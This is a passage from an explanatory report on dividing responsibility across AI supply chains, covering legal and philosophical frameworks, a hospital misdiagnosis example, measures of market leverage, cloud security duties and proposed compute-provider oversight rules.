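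Brown (2023) comes close to Calabresi's test in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an early framework for regulators published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Brown would give incentives to whoever is best placed to deal with a risk, while keeping the total cost of fixing problems low. He also asks who can provide information, who can act most effectively, and what contracts can settle. For instance, if customers can only query a model on the developer's servers, only the developer can change it, so the developer should bear the main duty.

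Brown finds a precedent in a 1916 ruling by New York's highest court against the carmaker Buick. Buick had to test the parts it put into its cars because neither the buyer nor the local dealer knew much about how Buick made the cars. A developer that buys labels is in much the same position as Buick was when it bought parts.

Contracts can divide the work more finely. A deployer might agree to watch for errors and report them, and the developer might agree to fix them. But Brown warns that small deployers often have to accept a large supplier's terms, so a contract may put the duty on the weakest party instead of the one best able to act. He also stresses the value of keeping a dated copy of an AI system as it was when the harm occurred. Without one, it may be impossible to tell whose part failed.

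### Hilbert's five layers of choice

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that people made choices at every stage that led to a model's output. This is a reply to developers, who sometimes say they can't answer for an output because nobody chose it. Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, sorts the choices people made into five layers.

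| Layer | What people choose | Who chooses in the hospital example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Objective | What the training rewards | The developer and its investors |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | Mainly the developer |
| 2. Deployment | Purpose, users, settings and safeguards | Mainly the software firm and the hospital |
| 3. Use | What to ask and whether to heed warnings | The doctor |
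| 4. Continuing care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | The hospital and the doctor |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice was this party's own, whether it led to a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much responsibility the party therefore bears. The more specifically a party aimed at the result, the more responsible it is. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land, whereas the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. A language model is like a die with very many sides. Its developer doesn't choose any particular answer but influences how often dangerous answers come up.

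This is a good reply to the excuse that models are unpredictable. But Hilbert's appeal to intention adds less than it seems to. Nobody in the hospital example wanted the product to miss an allergy, and when harm is unintended, Hilbert asks what each party knew or should have known, which amounts to Teichmann's foreseeability. The five layers also leave out compute providers, and training data suppliers come up only in a later discussion of unsolved problems.

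One of those problems is proof. Hilbert imagines a chatbot deployed as a health service that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. Its objective, its training and the decision to use it for health care all played a part, but the patient couldn't trace the answer to any particular design decision. Hilbert proposes that courts presume the product was defective if the harm was of a foreseeable kind. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

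### Dividing responsibility in the hospital example

Suppose the hospital's product also answers questions about recorded consultations. A doctor asks whether a patient mentioned any allergies, and the product answers that there were none. The doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient nearly dies.

Investigators find two causes. The labelling contractor's hurried workers approved confident answers without reading the whole conversation, so the model learned to guess when information was missing. The cloud company that runs the model catalogue also set the model, by default, to process only the last 20 minutes of a recording, and the patient mentioned the allergy at the start. The model would have warned that the recording was incomplete if the labels had been better, and would have found the allergy with a different setting.

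| Criterion | Who should answer for the bad labels? | Who should answer for the setting? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Contractor and developer | Cloud company and software firm |
| Foreseeability | Developer, which knows that models guess | Software firm, which knows that consultations run long |
| Benefit | Everyone who sells or uses the product | Everyone who sells or uses the product |
| Capability | Developer | Software firm |
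| Lowest cost | Software firm, by checking the patient's record | Software firm, by changing the setting |
| Hilbert's layers | Developer (training) | Software firm (deployment) |

Most of the criteria make the developer responsible for the labels. The contractor wrote them, but the developer chose the contractor, set the deadlines and could have checked a sample. The contractor should answer to the developer for poor work. Only the cost test makes the software firm responsible, because a check against the patient's record would catch the mistake whatever its origin. The firm should add that check, but if it alone were responsible, the developer would have little reason to correct labels that also affect banks and law firms using the same model.

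Responsibility for the setting is harder to divide. The cloud company chose the default but can't know how long every customer's recordings are, so it should state the limit clearly and issue a warning whenever it cuts a recording short. The software firm knows how its customers use the product, so it should then choose a suitable setting. If the cloud company cut recordings short without telling anyone, most of the responsibility moves back to it, because the software firm had no reason to suspect a problem.

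The table leaves out the doctor, who is often the easiest party to sue. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* objects that holding clinicians fully liable lets developers and hospitals pass on the risks of opaque systems they control. But clinicians who can simply rely on certified systems may stop using their own judgement. In this example, the doctor should have looked at the allergy list before prescribing, but that doesn't excuse the companies whose product reported no problem.

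The patient's compensation also depends on whether each company owes only its own share. Suppose the loss is $1 million, and a court assigns 40% of the responsibility to the developer, 40% to the software firm and 20% to the cloud company. If each owes only its own share and the software firm is bankrupt, the patient receives $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which can then try to recover the cloud company's share. Hilbert supports this rule where nobody can cleanly separate the contributions, which is the case here. Fixing either fault would have prevented the harm, and the percentages are a judgement about fault that no measurement could confirm.

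### The problem of many hands

So far, each party's mistake has been easy to identify, but in a large organisation or market, hundreds of people may contribute to a harm, none of them decisively. Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is if anything worse in a supply chain than in government, because no one is in charge of all the companies.

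Thompson thinks that people give up on individual responsibility too early. In *Designing Responsibility*, he rejects the excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". A developer might say this about buying a dubious dataset that its rivals also wanted. If the excuse works for one buyer, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible for the purchase. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no one else been ready to do the same.

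He also recommends describing the harm more narrowly. It may be impossible to say who was responsible for all the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but much easier to say who neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, it is probably possible to identify who decided to skip the checks on a batch of medical labels, even though no one is obviously responsible for "unsafe AI".

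Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" covers. Responsibility is fragmented when different people answer for different features of the outcome, as the developer and the software firm do in the hospital example. A responsibility void occurs when nobody can be held responsible for the outcome. Reed and colleagues describe how a void might arise in an AI supply chain when several companies each make reasonable choices that fail in combination. More careful tracing helps with fragmentation but not with a void, because there is no fault to find.

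### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that people can owe one another justice because the same social and economic processes connect them, even if they live under different governments. She holds that everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to help change it, even when nobody is at fault.

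Young contrasts her social connection model with a "liability model", which looks for a culprit. According to the abstract of *Responsibility and global justice*, the social connection model questions background conditions that people normally take for granted, doesn't isolate perpetrators, and looks forward more than back. People share the responsibility and can discharge it only by acting together. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) gives the example of people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. They do nothing morally wrong by buying them, but they have a political responsibility to join the struggle against the conditions in which the clothes were made.

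Rising electricity prices near data centres, which no single developer causes, have a similar structure. Young's model doesn't ask every contributor to do the same thing. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, lists the four parameters that guide what each should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Applied to electricity, they might work like this:

- **Power** is influence over the process. The largest developers and cloud companies can choose where to build and when to run their machines, so they should do more than a small start-up.
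- **Privilege** belongs to those who gain from the present arrangement. A profitable cloud company can afford to pay for new power lines.
- **Interest** means a stake in change. Households with high bills have the strongest reason to press for new rules, and Young includes victims among those who share responsibility.
- **Collective ability** is the capacity to act together through existing organisations. An industry association or a consumer group can start sooner than scattered individuals.

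Young's parameter of power resembles Teichmann's control and capability, and her parameter of privilege resembles benefit. She has no counterpart to foreseeability because she isn't trying to establish blame. Her parameters conflict, because the households with the most interest in lower bills usually have the least power.

Gunnemyr separates the question of who is responsible from the question of what each should do. Young answers the first by looking at who takes part in the process, but Gunnemyr argues that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. The electricity example gives this some support. A state regulator that uses no AI could do a lot about the bills, while someone who asks a chatbot one question a month can hardly have a meaningful duty just because they add to demand. Young's parameters are therefore more convincing than her account of who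 is responsible.

### Liability by market share

Courts have sometimes had to divide damages among companies without knowing which of them caused the harm. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California Supreme Court case, concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later Judith Sindell couldn't show which of them had made the pills her mother took.

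The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. A company with 10% of the market would pay $100,000 of a $1 million loss. It probably didn't make the pills in any one case, but over many cases it would pay for roughly as much harm as its own pills had caused.

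This reasoning depends on the products being equally dangerous. It could work if several data brokers sold identical copies of a tampered dataset and nobody could tell which copy had reached a model. It would work badly for the models themselves because they differ in safety, so a careful developer with many customers would pay for the mistakes of a careless one with few. Market share also has no obvious measure, since a developer's share of users may be very different from its share of revenue or computing power.

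Electricity is easier to measure, because kilowatt-hours are interchangeable and meters record who used them. But the DES manufacturers had allegedly sold a dangerous drug, whereas buying electricity is not a wrong. A levy to pay for new power lines could fairly be based on each buyer's share of demand, without anyone having to prove fault.

### When shared duties become nobody's

Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything. Interviews with 27 AI practitioners, cited by Brown, provide some evidence of this. The practitioners readily acknowledged the harms of AI systems but saw addressing them as somebody else's job, almost always someone outside their own team. Young's model looks especially vulnerable to this objection, because it names no culprit and asks for action that nobody can complete alone.

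The usual reply is that a joint institution can turn a vague shared duty into specific individual ones. Developers that use the same open-source library, for instance, could set up a body to maintain it. Each developer would then have to contribute money, report the flaws it finds and install the fixes. A developer that refused to join or pay could no longer excuse itself by saying that the duty belonged to the whole group.

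Thompson gives a similar answer for large organisations. After a failure, investigators should separate personal mistakes from structural faults, then appoint specific people to monitor the structure and correct it or recommend changes. If these overseers neglect their task, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people, though with better-defined duties.

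Companies often use a simpler version of this idea and name one accountable party for each task. This works well within a contract, but nobody is in a position to do it for the electricity market or the public web. A government or an industry body has to create the role and give whoever holds it some authority over companies that don't want to cooperate.

Joint institutions can also pay victims. Hilbert describes several American models for harm that nobody can divide precisely. Under the Superfund law on polluted land, each polluter has the burden of proving that it owes less. Nuclear operators must contribute to pooled insurance. A tax on each vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund, and about 60% of the fund's awards are settlements made without a government finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert wants such funds to supplement lawsuits over fault, which is wise because a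 company that pays the same whatever it does has little reason to improve. Charging careless companies more would help, but the fund's managers would need to judge what each company controlled and should have foreseen.

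## How is influence over infrastructure measured?

Wood would ask more of companies that have more leverage, but he doesn't say how to measure that leverage. Researchers and regulators have tried methods that describe a company's position in the whole industry, and others that examine one relationship at a time, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft. Different methods can make the same company look powerful or dependent.

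### A map of the AI industry

Cen and colleagues built their map of the AI supply chain from public documents. They started with 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For each one, a program searched Google for news of partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. It collected about 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model read each document twice and recorded who took part in each relationship it found, what kind of relationship it was, which organisation was upstream, and whether the deal was in force or only proposed.

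The researchers then merged different names for the same organisation and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They counted each kind of relationship between two organisations once for every month in which a document reports it, so a partnership that stays in the news collects many links. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, have links in 48 separate months.

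To test the language model's work, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original documents. Forty-five were correct in every field they checked. They couldn't check the sources of four others, and in the last case the model had labelled an established deal as a proposal. This shows that the relationships on the map are mostly real, but not how many are missing. The searches were in English, centred on 36 companies, and could not find private deals. About 80% of the relationships rest on a single document, which may be an exaggerated press release.

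### Who comes first depends on the measure

Cen and colleagues score the organisations on several measures. The first four below cover supply, investment, partnerships and similar ties. The SpringRank result covers only supply.

| Measure | What a high score means | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degree | The organisation has many links | Google |
| Betweenness | It lies on many of the shortest routes between other organisations | Google |
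| PageRank | It has links from organisations that themselves score highly | OpenAI |
| Two-hop descendants | Many organisations are one or two steps downstream of it | NVIDIA |
| SpringRank | It mostly supplies others and seldom receives from them | TSMC |

SpringRank treats each link as a spring that is at rest when the supplier sits one level above its customer. Each organisation's score is its height once all the springs have settled. The method works even when two companies supply each other, as Google and Anthropic do.

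Whether a developer appears to have influence depends heavily on the measure used. OpenAI ranks first by PageRank, but only sixth by two-hop descendants among the 15 best-connected organisations. Even its first place is ambiguous, because links on the map run from supplier to customer and from investor to recipient, and PageRank usually passes scores along in the same direction. OpenAI may therefore score highly because powerful companies supply and fund it, which is closer to dependence than to influence.

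TSMC ranks first on SpringRank, which measures how far upstream a company is, even though it has only 158 links and Google has more than 1,300. But a company can be far upstream and still be easy to replace. The compute provider GMI Cloud ranks fourth on SpringRank, while NVIDIA is not in the top six.

None of these scores measures leverage in Ruggie's sense. The number of two-hop descendants comes closest to measuring impact, because it indicates how far a fault in a company's product could spread. But a developer that wants its cloud provider to fix a security flaw needs influence over a company above it in the chain, and the number of companies below it is at best indirect evidence of that influence.

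The map is more useful for finding the "control points" that the OECD advises companies to concentrate on. Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the organisations into groups whose members have many links to each other, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own group. In compute, NVIDIA has 165 and its competitor AMD is second with 48. A problem at NVIDIA would therefore affect many parts of the industry that otherwise have little to do with each other.

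### How concentrated is each layer?

A developer with few alternative suppliers can't easily threaten to leave. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the market shares. Suppose four cloud companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

On this concentration index, a monopoly scores 1 and four equal firms score 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so a score of 0.3 is equivalent to about 3.3 equal firms.

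Cen and colleagues apply the index to links between companies, so a company's "share" is its share of the links in that layer.

| Layer | Companies | HHI | Equal firms with the same score | Links held by the top tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 740 | 0.054 | 18 | 86% |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 | 85% |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 | 71% |

By this measure, compute is the most concentrated layer and data the least. But a link can be anything from a software trial to a lease worth billions, so the index doesn't reflect money or power. Cen and colleagues expect an index based on revenue to be higher. Figures for the European cloud market, though it isn't the same market as the map's compute layer, suggest they are right. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts Amazon Web Services' share at 30% and Microsoft Azure's at 25%.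 Those two shares alone would contribute 0.15 to an index for that market, almost three times the score for the map's whole compute layer.

The search method may also have affected the scores. Cen and colleagues looked up 36 model providers by name, so those companies were bound to collect a lot of links. The researchers take the score for models, equivalent to 28 firms, as a sign of good coverage because it is below 36, but it could also be a result of where they looked.

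The paper concludes that concentration across the whole network is rising. Two of its measures support this: the share of links held by the top tenth of organisations, and the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all shares are equal) to 1 (one organisation has everything). Both fell during 2023 but have risen overall. However, the paper also lists the equal-firms number (1/HHI) among its rising measures, and a rise in that number means less concentration.

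These trends can occur together. An industry might start with ten equal firms, so the top tenth is one firm with 10% of the links and the equal-firms number is 10. Some years later, it might have 20 sizeable firms with 4.5% of the links each and 100 tiny ones with 0.1% each. The top tenth is now 12 firms with 54% of the links, and the equal-firms number is about 25. The industry has become more unequal because so many tiny firms joined it, but it also has twice as many sizeable firms. A developer looking for another supplier cares mostly about the sizeable firms, so the paper's evidence doesn't show that developers' options are shrinking. The trend in compute may differ from that in the whole network, though.

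### What the contracts contain

Public documents often show that two companies have a deal but seldom reveal its terms. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, can compel companies to disclose them. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what FTC staff found, though not every term applied to every partnership.

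- **Ownership and revenue.** The cloud companies had publicly reported investments of about $24 billion. They received significant equity and rights to some of the developers' revenue. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no votes.
- **Control.** Some agreements gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, or the chance to influence the developer through board seats and rights to be consulted.
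- **Spending.** The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's own cloud services.
- **Information.** The cloud companies could see sensitive technical and financial information, which they might use to build competing models.

Most of these terms give the cloud company influence over the developer. In return, the developers got discounted computing and plans to design the cloud companies' chips around the needs of the developers' models. A cloud company that has invested billions in a developer and designs chips for it also has good reason to listen to its complaints. But the evidence is much stronger for the cloud company's influence over the developer.

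The report is the best public evidence on how these deals worked, but it is dated. The companies provided information only up to September 2024, and the published version is partly redacted. By April 2026, a document in Cen and colleagues' collection described Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as no longer exclusive. Their map also contains an older entry that lists Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology as exclusive, so users have to check the dates. A follow-up report is far from certain. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered even the original report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

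### Share of sales and the cost of leaving

A customer's share of a supplier's sales is a rough measure of how much the supplier depends on that customer. AWS had sales of $128.7 billion in 2025, according to Amazon's annual accounts, as quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A developer that paid AWS $10 billion a year would account for about 8% of those sales, and a start-up that paid $50 million would account for about 0.04%.

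A developer's measured influence over a supplier depends on which of the supplier's sales are counted. Reddit licenses its users' posts to OpenAI for an estimated $70 million, according to one of the articles that Cen and colleagues collected. If that is a yearly sum, it is about half the yearly revenue of the category that includes Reddit's data licensing, which brought in $35 million in one quarter of 2025. It is a much smaller share of Reddit's total revenue, most of which comes from advertising. OpenAI would therefore have considerable leverage over how Reddit runs its licensing business, but less over the rest of the site.

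Outsiders often can't do this calculation. OpenAI committed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft doesn't report Azure's revenue separately.

Even a large customer has little leverage if the supplier can easily replace it. Suppose a developer brings a compute provider $10 million of profit a year and wants the provider to spend $2 million a year on better security. If the provider could make $9 million by renting the same chips to another customer, losing the developer would cost it only $1 million, so it would do better to refuse. If the next customer would bring in only $4 million, losing the developer would cost $6 million, and the provider would do better to agree.

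The provider must also believe that the developer might leave. The FTC's staff distinguish contractual obstacles, such as exclusivity clauses and spending commitments, from technical ones. Both make it harder to change cloud providers or to use several at once. A developer that has committed to pay for ten years, for example, can't credibly threaten to move that spending to another provider. Developers therefore usually have the most leverage before they sign a contract and when it comes up for renewal.

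### When regulators call a cloud provider dominant

Competition regulators also examine whether customers can leave, and they can see evidence that researchers can't. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a "gatekeeper" is a large platform that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The law presumes a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

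AWS and Azure don't meet the law's numerical thresholds, but the European Commission can designate a service on other evidence. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the Commission announced its preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*, the Commission cited their turnover, their many users, the difficulty and expense of switching, and capacity and investment that seemed to have outpaced their rivals'. It also said AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud provider. In early December 2026, TechRadar reported that a final decision was likely within weeks. If the Commission designates the two services, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply.

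Britain has been slower to act on cloud. DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported that an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found competition in cloud services was not working well. The inquiry recommended investigating whether AWS and Microsoft had "strategic market status", which the CMA gives to companies with a strong position in a digital market and which lets it impose rules on their conduct. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft this status for business software such as Word and Excel, rather than for cloud services. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling. On cloud, The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* reports that AWS and Microsoft had started to connect their data centres with rivals' and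 had dropped the fees they charged departing customers to move their data. The CMA wanted them to do more and kept open the option of a formal investigation.

Financial regulators are more concerned with what would happen if a provider failed. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they decide whether a technology provider is "critical" by looking at how many important financial firms rely on it, whether those firms use it for essential work, and how hard it would be to replace. A provider with a modest share of the cloud market could be critical if enough banks used it.

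Gatekeeper status would be good evidence that an ordinary customer of AWS or Azure, such as a hospital, has little leverage. It would be weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has little leverage, because they buy enough to negotiate terms that a hospital could not get.

### Does a change upstream survive downstream?

A company may succeed in changing one part of the supply chain but fail to change the final product. Hopkins and colleagues tested this with more than 10,000 small image-recognition models that distinguished land birds from water birds. The water birds in the pictures appeared over water twice as often as over land, so a model could rely on the background instead of the bird. The researchers treated this reliance as a stand-in for discrimination, with the background representing a person's race or sex.

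The researchers first trained "upstream" models with a penalty, ranging from zero to very strong, for treating the two backgrounds differently. They then adapted each model on new pictures, as a downstream company would, and applied a penalty at that stage too.

The adapted models did not always keep the fairness of the originals. But the stronger the upstream penalty, the more accuracy a downstream model had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The type of penalty used upstream affected this trade-off more than the type used downstream. Hopkins and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model:

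(ε_down ÷ ε_up) × C₁ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η × C₂

Here ε_up and ε_down show how much the upstream and downstream models still depend on the feature that the upstream developer wanted to remove. The downstream company may want to remove a different feature, and η shows how much its model still depends on that one. ‖r‖ is the overall size of the numbers that the downstream company adjusts, and C₁ and C₂ are factors that vary with the models. Undoing the upstream constraint raises ε_down and the minimum size of ‖r‖, while pursuing the company's own goal lowers η and the maximum size. The more the company tries to do both, the narrower the range of possible sizes becomes.

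An AI developer can therefore influence a customer's product but cannot guarantee how it behaves. The experiment may overstate how long that influence lasts, because the researchers adapted only the final layer of each model. A company that retrained a whole language model might be able to change more of its behavior.

Hopkins and colleagues also found that information can become less accurate as it passes along a chain of companies. They studied explanations of a model's decisions, where each company knows only its own model and relies on its suppliers to explain theirs. In the worst case, the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If each handover doubled the error, three handovers would multiply it by eight, not counting any new errors each company added. A developer that relies on its contractor's account of a subcontractor faces a similar problem, although security reports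 differ from model explanations, and it will find it hard to correct faults it hears about third-hand.

### Judging a developer's influence over one supplier

These methods can be combined into a short procedure. The table applies it to the labelling contractor with the insecure server, using invented figures.

| Step | Example | Is the information public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Define the change and estimate its cost to the supplier | Shutting former staff out of the server costs $100,000 | Rarely |
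| 2. Confirm that the relationship is current, and find out when the contract ends | The contract has six months to run | The relationship often is; the end date rarely is |
| 3. Calculate the developer's share of the supplier's sales | $30 million of $100 million, or 30% | Total sales are, if the supplier is a listed company; the developer's payments usually aren't |
| 4. Compare what each side would lose if they parted | The contractor needs a year to replace the work; the developer needs two months to move it | Market prices partly are; the companies' own costs aren't |
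| 5. Look for other sources of power on both sides | The developer may inspect the server; the contractor has experts who are hard to find elsewhere | Large shareholdings often are; inspection rights rarely are |
| 6. Look for other customers who might help | Two other developers use the same contractor | Often, through news reports or the map by Cen and colleagues |

The developer in this example has strong leverage because the contractor would struggle without its business and the repair is cheap. But this result applies only to this request. If the developer asked the contractor to double its workers' pay, providing 30% of the contractor's sales might not be enough to secure agreement.

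An outsider can often complete only parts of the second and sixth steps. The developer can estimate its leverage much better because it knows what it pays, what its contract allows and how easily it could leave. But it has a motive to underestimate that leverage if having more would mean a stronger duty to act. An auditor with access to the contract and invoices could check the estimate.

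## Who answers for risks in rented and traded compute?

A developer that rents chips keeps its most valuable possession, the model, on another company's machines, under a contract with that company. It also competes for chips and electricity with everyone else who needs them, including phone buyers and households, with whom it has no contract.

### How cloud companies and customers divide security

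When businesses first moved their software to rented computers, it was unclear whether the cloud company or the customer was liable for a breach. The industry settled on a "shared responsibility model". Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* explains that the provider handles security *of* the cloud and the customer handles security *in* the cloud. The provider is at fault if a thief carries a disk out of the building, while the customer is at fault if a thief logs in with a password that one of its engineers posted online.

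The dividing line depends on how much the customer rents:

| What the customer rents | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw machines | Building, hardware and the software that lets customers share a machine | Operating system, applications, data and accounts |
| A platform for building software | All of that, plus the operating system and tools | Its own application, data and accounts |
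| A finished application | Nearly everything | Its data, its users' accounts and how they use the product |

A developer that trains models generally rents raw machines, so it has the longest list of duties. When it sells access to the model, it also becomes a provider. OpenAI, for example, supplies models to others while using Microsoft's cloud (Huang, 2024, *Reflections on NIST Symposium in September 2024, Part 2*). A hospital that uses such a model depends on how duties are divided between the cloud company and the developer, and between the developer and the hospital, although it negotiated at most the second division.

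The second division is less settled than the first. The Security Boulevard article comes from a company that looks for flaws in AI tools. When the company reported flaws outside the model, such as weaknesses in AI browsers, vendors almost always replied that these were not their problem. This is one company's experience, but the vendors had an obvious reason to disclaim responsibility.

### Why model weights strain the arrangement

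In the cloud industry's scheme, a model's weights (its parameters) are customer data, which the developer must protect. But the developer can't do that alone. It can encrypt the weights on a disk or while they travel over a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone with enough control over the machine could then copy them. "Confidential computing" reduces this danger by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the chip. The developer must still trust the chip's designer and the people who can physically reach the machine.

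The damage from a theft is also hard to contain, because a developer can't recall stolen weights or block the people who misuse them. Much of the harm could fall on people outside the contract, so it isn't enough for the provider to compensate the developer.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments could set security standards for data centres that hold the most capable models, as the United States already does for those that hold medical and defence data. The standards would protect each model's training data and design as well as its weights. Large providers can spread the cost of guards and specialists over many customers, so they can often take these precautions for less than anyone else. But Heim and colleagues stress that the developer's own security must also be sound, because a secure data centre doesn't help if the developer's staff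 give away access to the model.

A customer may not know who has access to its machines. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US Defense Department systems for nearly a decade. American "digital escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge their work. Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement, but senior Pentagon officials said they hadn't known about it, and the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 didn't mention foreign engineers. Congress has since banned engineers in China from doing this work.

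The case did not involve model weights, but few customers have more leverage over their providers than the Pentagon, and it could not use it against a danger it had not noticed. An AI developer should at least ask its provider which people, in which countries, can administer the machines it uses, because ignorance is a weak excuse if it never asked.

The developer and the provider also see different things while a model is training:

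| | Developer | Compute provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can enter the building? | Knows only what the provider discloses | Knows |
| How much computing does the job use? | Knows | Knows from billing and usage records |
| Is the job training a model or running one? | Knows | Can probably tell from the pattern of use |
| What data and safety tests does the job involve? | Knows | Can't tell without access to the customer's code and data |
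| Who can stop the job? | Can, through its own software | Can, by cutting off the machines |

Either the developer or the compute provider can stop a dangerous job, but the developer is much more likely to know that it is dangerous. A provider that cuts off a customer by mistake may also shut down a service that hospitals rely on. It makes sense for the developer to have the main duty to stop its own jobs, and for the provider to act when the developer can't or won't.

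### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues would give compute providers a larger role, as intermediaries between developers and governments. Banks already check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines keep passenger records and refuse to let some people board. Compute suits this kind of oversight because large clusters are hard to hide, their use is measurable, and their owners can exclude a customer. The proposal has four parts:

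- **Securing.** The provider protects models and data from theft and sabotage.
- **Record keeping.** It keeps basic information about who used how much computing, which also helps investigators after an incident.
- **Verification.** It checks customers' identities and whether their activities match what they have reported.
- **Enforcement.** It limits or cuts off access for customers that break the rules.

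The provider doesn't need to read a customer's code to estimate the size of a training run. It can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the time they run. For 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ calculations

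If the law required developers to report runs above 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the provider could tell that this customer should have filed a report, but not whether the model was safe.

The proposal is aimed at the few companies that can afford runs of this size. It also covers companies that own their data centres, because otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. But this leaves companies such as Google to check on themselves. A cloud company that has invested billions in a developer also has a reason to be lenient with it. An outside auditor would be more credible in both cases.

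### The 2024 proposal and its critics

The US Commerce Department proposed a limited version of this in January 2024. The draft rule would have required American cloud companies to set up programmes to identify their foreign customers and to report any who trained highly capable models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024). The department received 522 submissions, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

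Privacy was one objection. ITIF, a think tank that studies technology policy, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that collecting and sharing customers' details would expose them to new risks. Heim and colleagues reply that oversight of the largest training runs concerns a handful of companies, and that privacy laws mainly protect individuals. This is a good defence of their own plan but a weaker one of the Commerce Department's, which would have required identity checks on foreign customers of every size.

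Critics also expected customers to avoid the rule. Some whose submissions Akin Gump summarises predicted that even honest developers would move to providers outside the United States. SIIA, a software trade association, doubted that identity checks would deter malicious customers and thought the cost would hurt small businesses. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks but wanted the department to postpone the monitoring of AI models until allied countries had similar rules. Heim and colleagues agree that the scheme depends on other countries joining.

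A customer could also split its work among several providers. If three companies each hosted a third of the training run above, each would see about 10²⁵ calculations, and none would find a run above the threshold. In 2024 Heim and colleagues could reply that training a large model required chips in one place. That requirement weakens as developers learn to link distant data centres, and regulators would then need to combine records from several providers.

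The hardest problem is that a provider can learn little about the work its customers run. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can't currently verify what data a customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, and that customers might disguise one kind of job as another. They hope confidential computing will eventually let a developer prove such facts without revealing its secrets. Until then, a provider can answer for knowing its customers and noticing very large runs, but it can't vouch for the models those customers produce.

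### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department has since imposed customer checks for a different purpose. American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as data centres there began selling computing power to customers in China.

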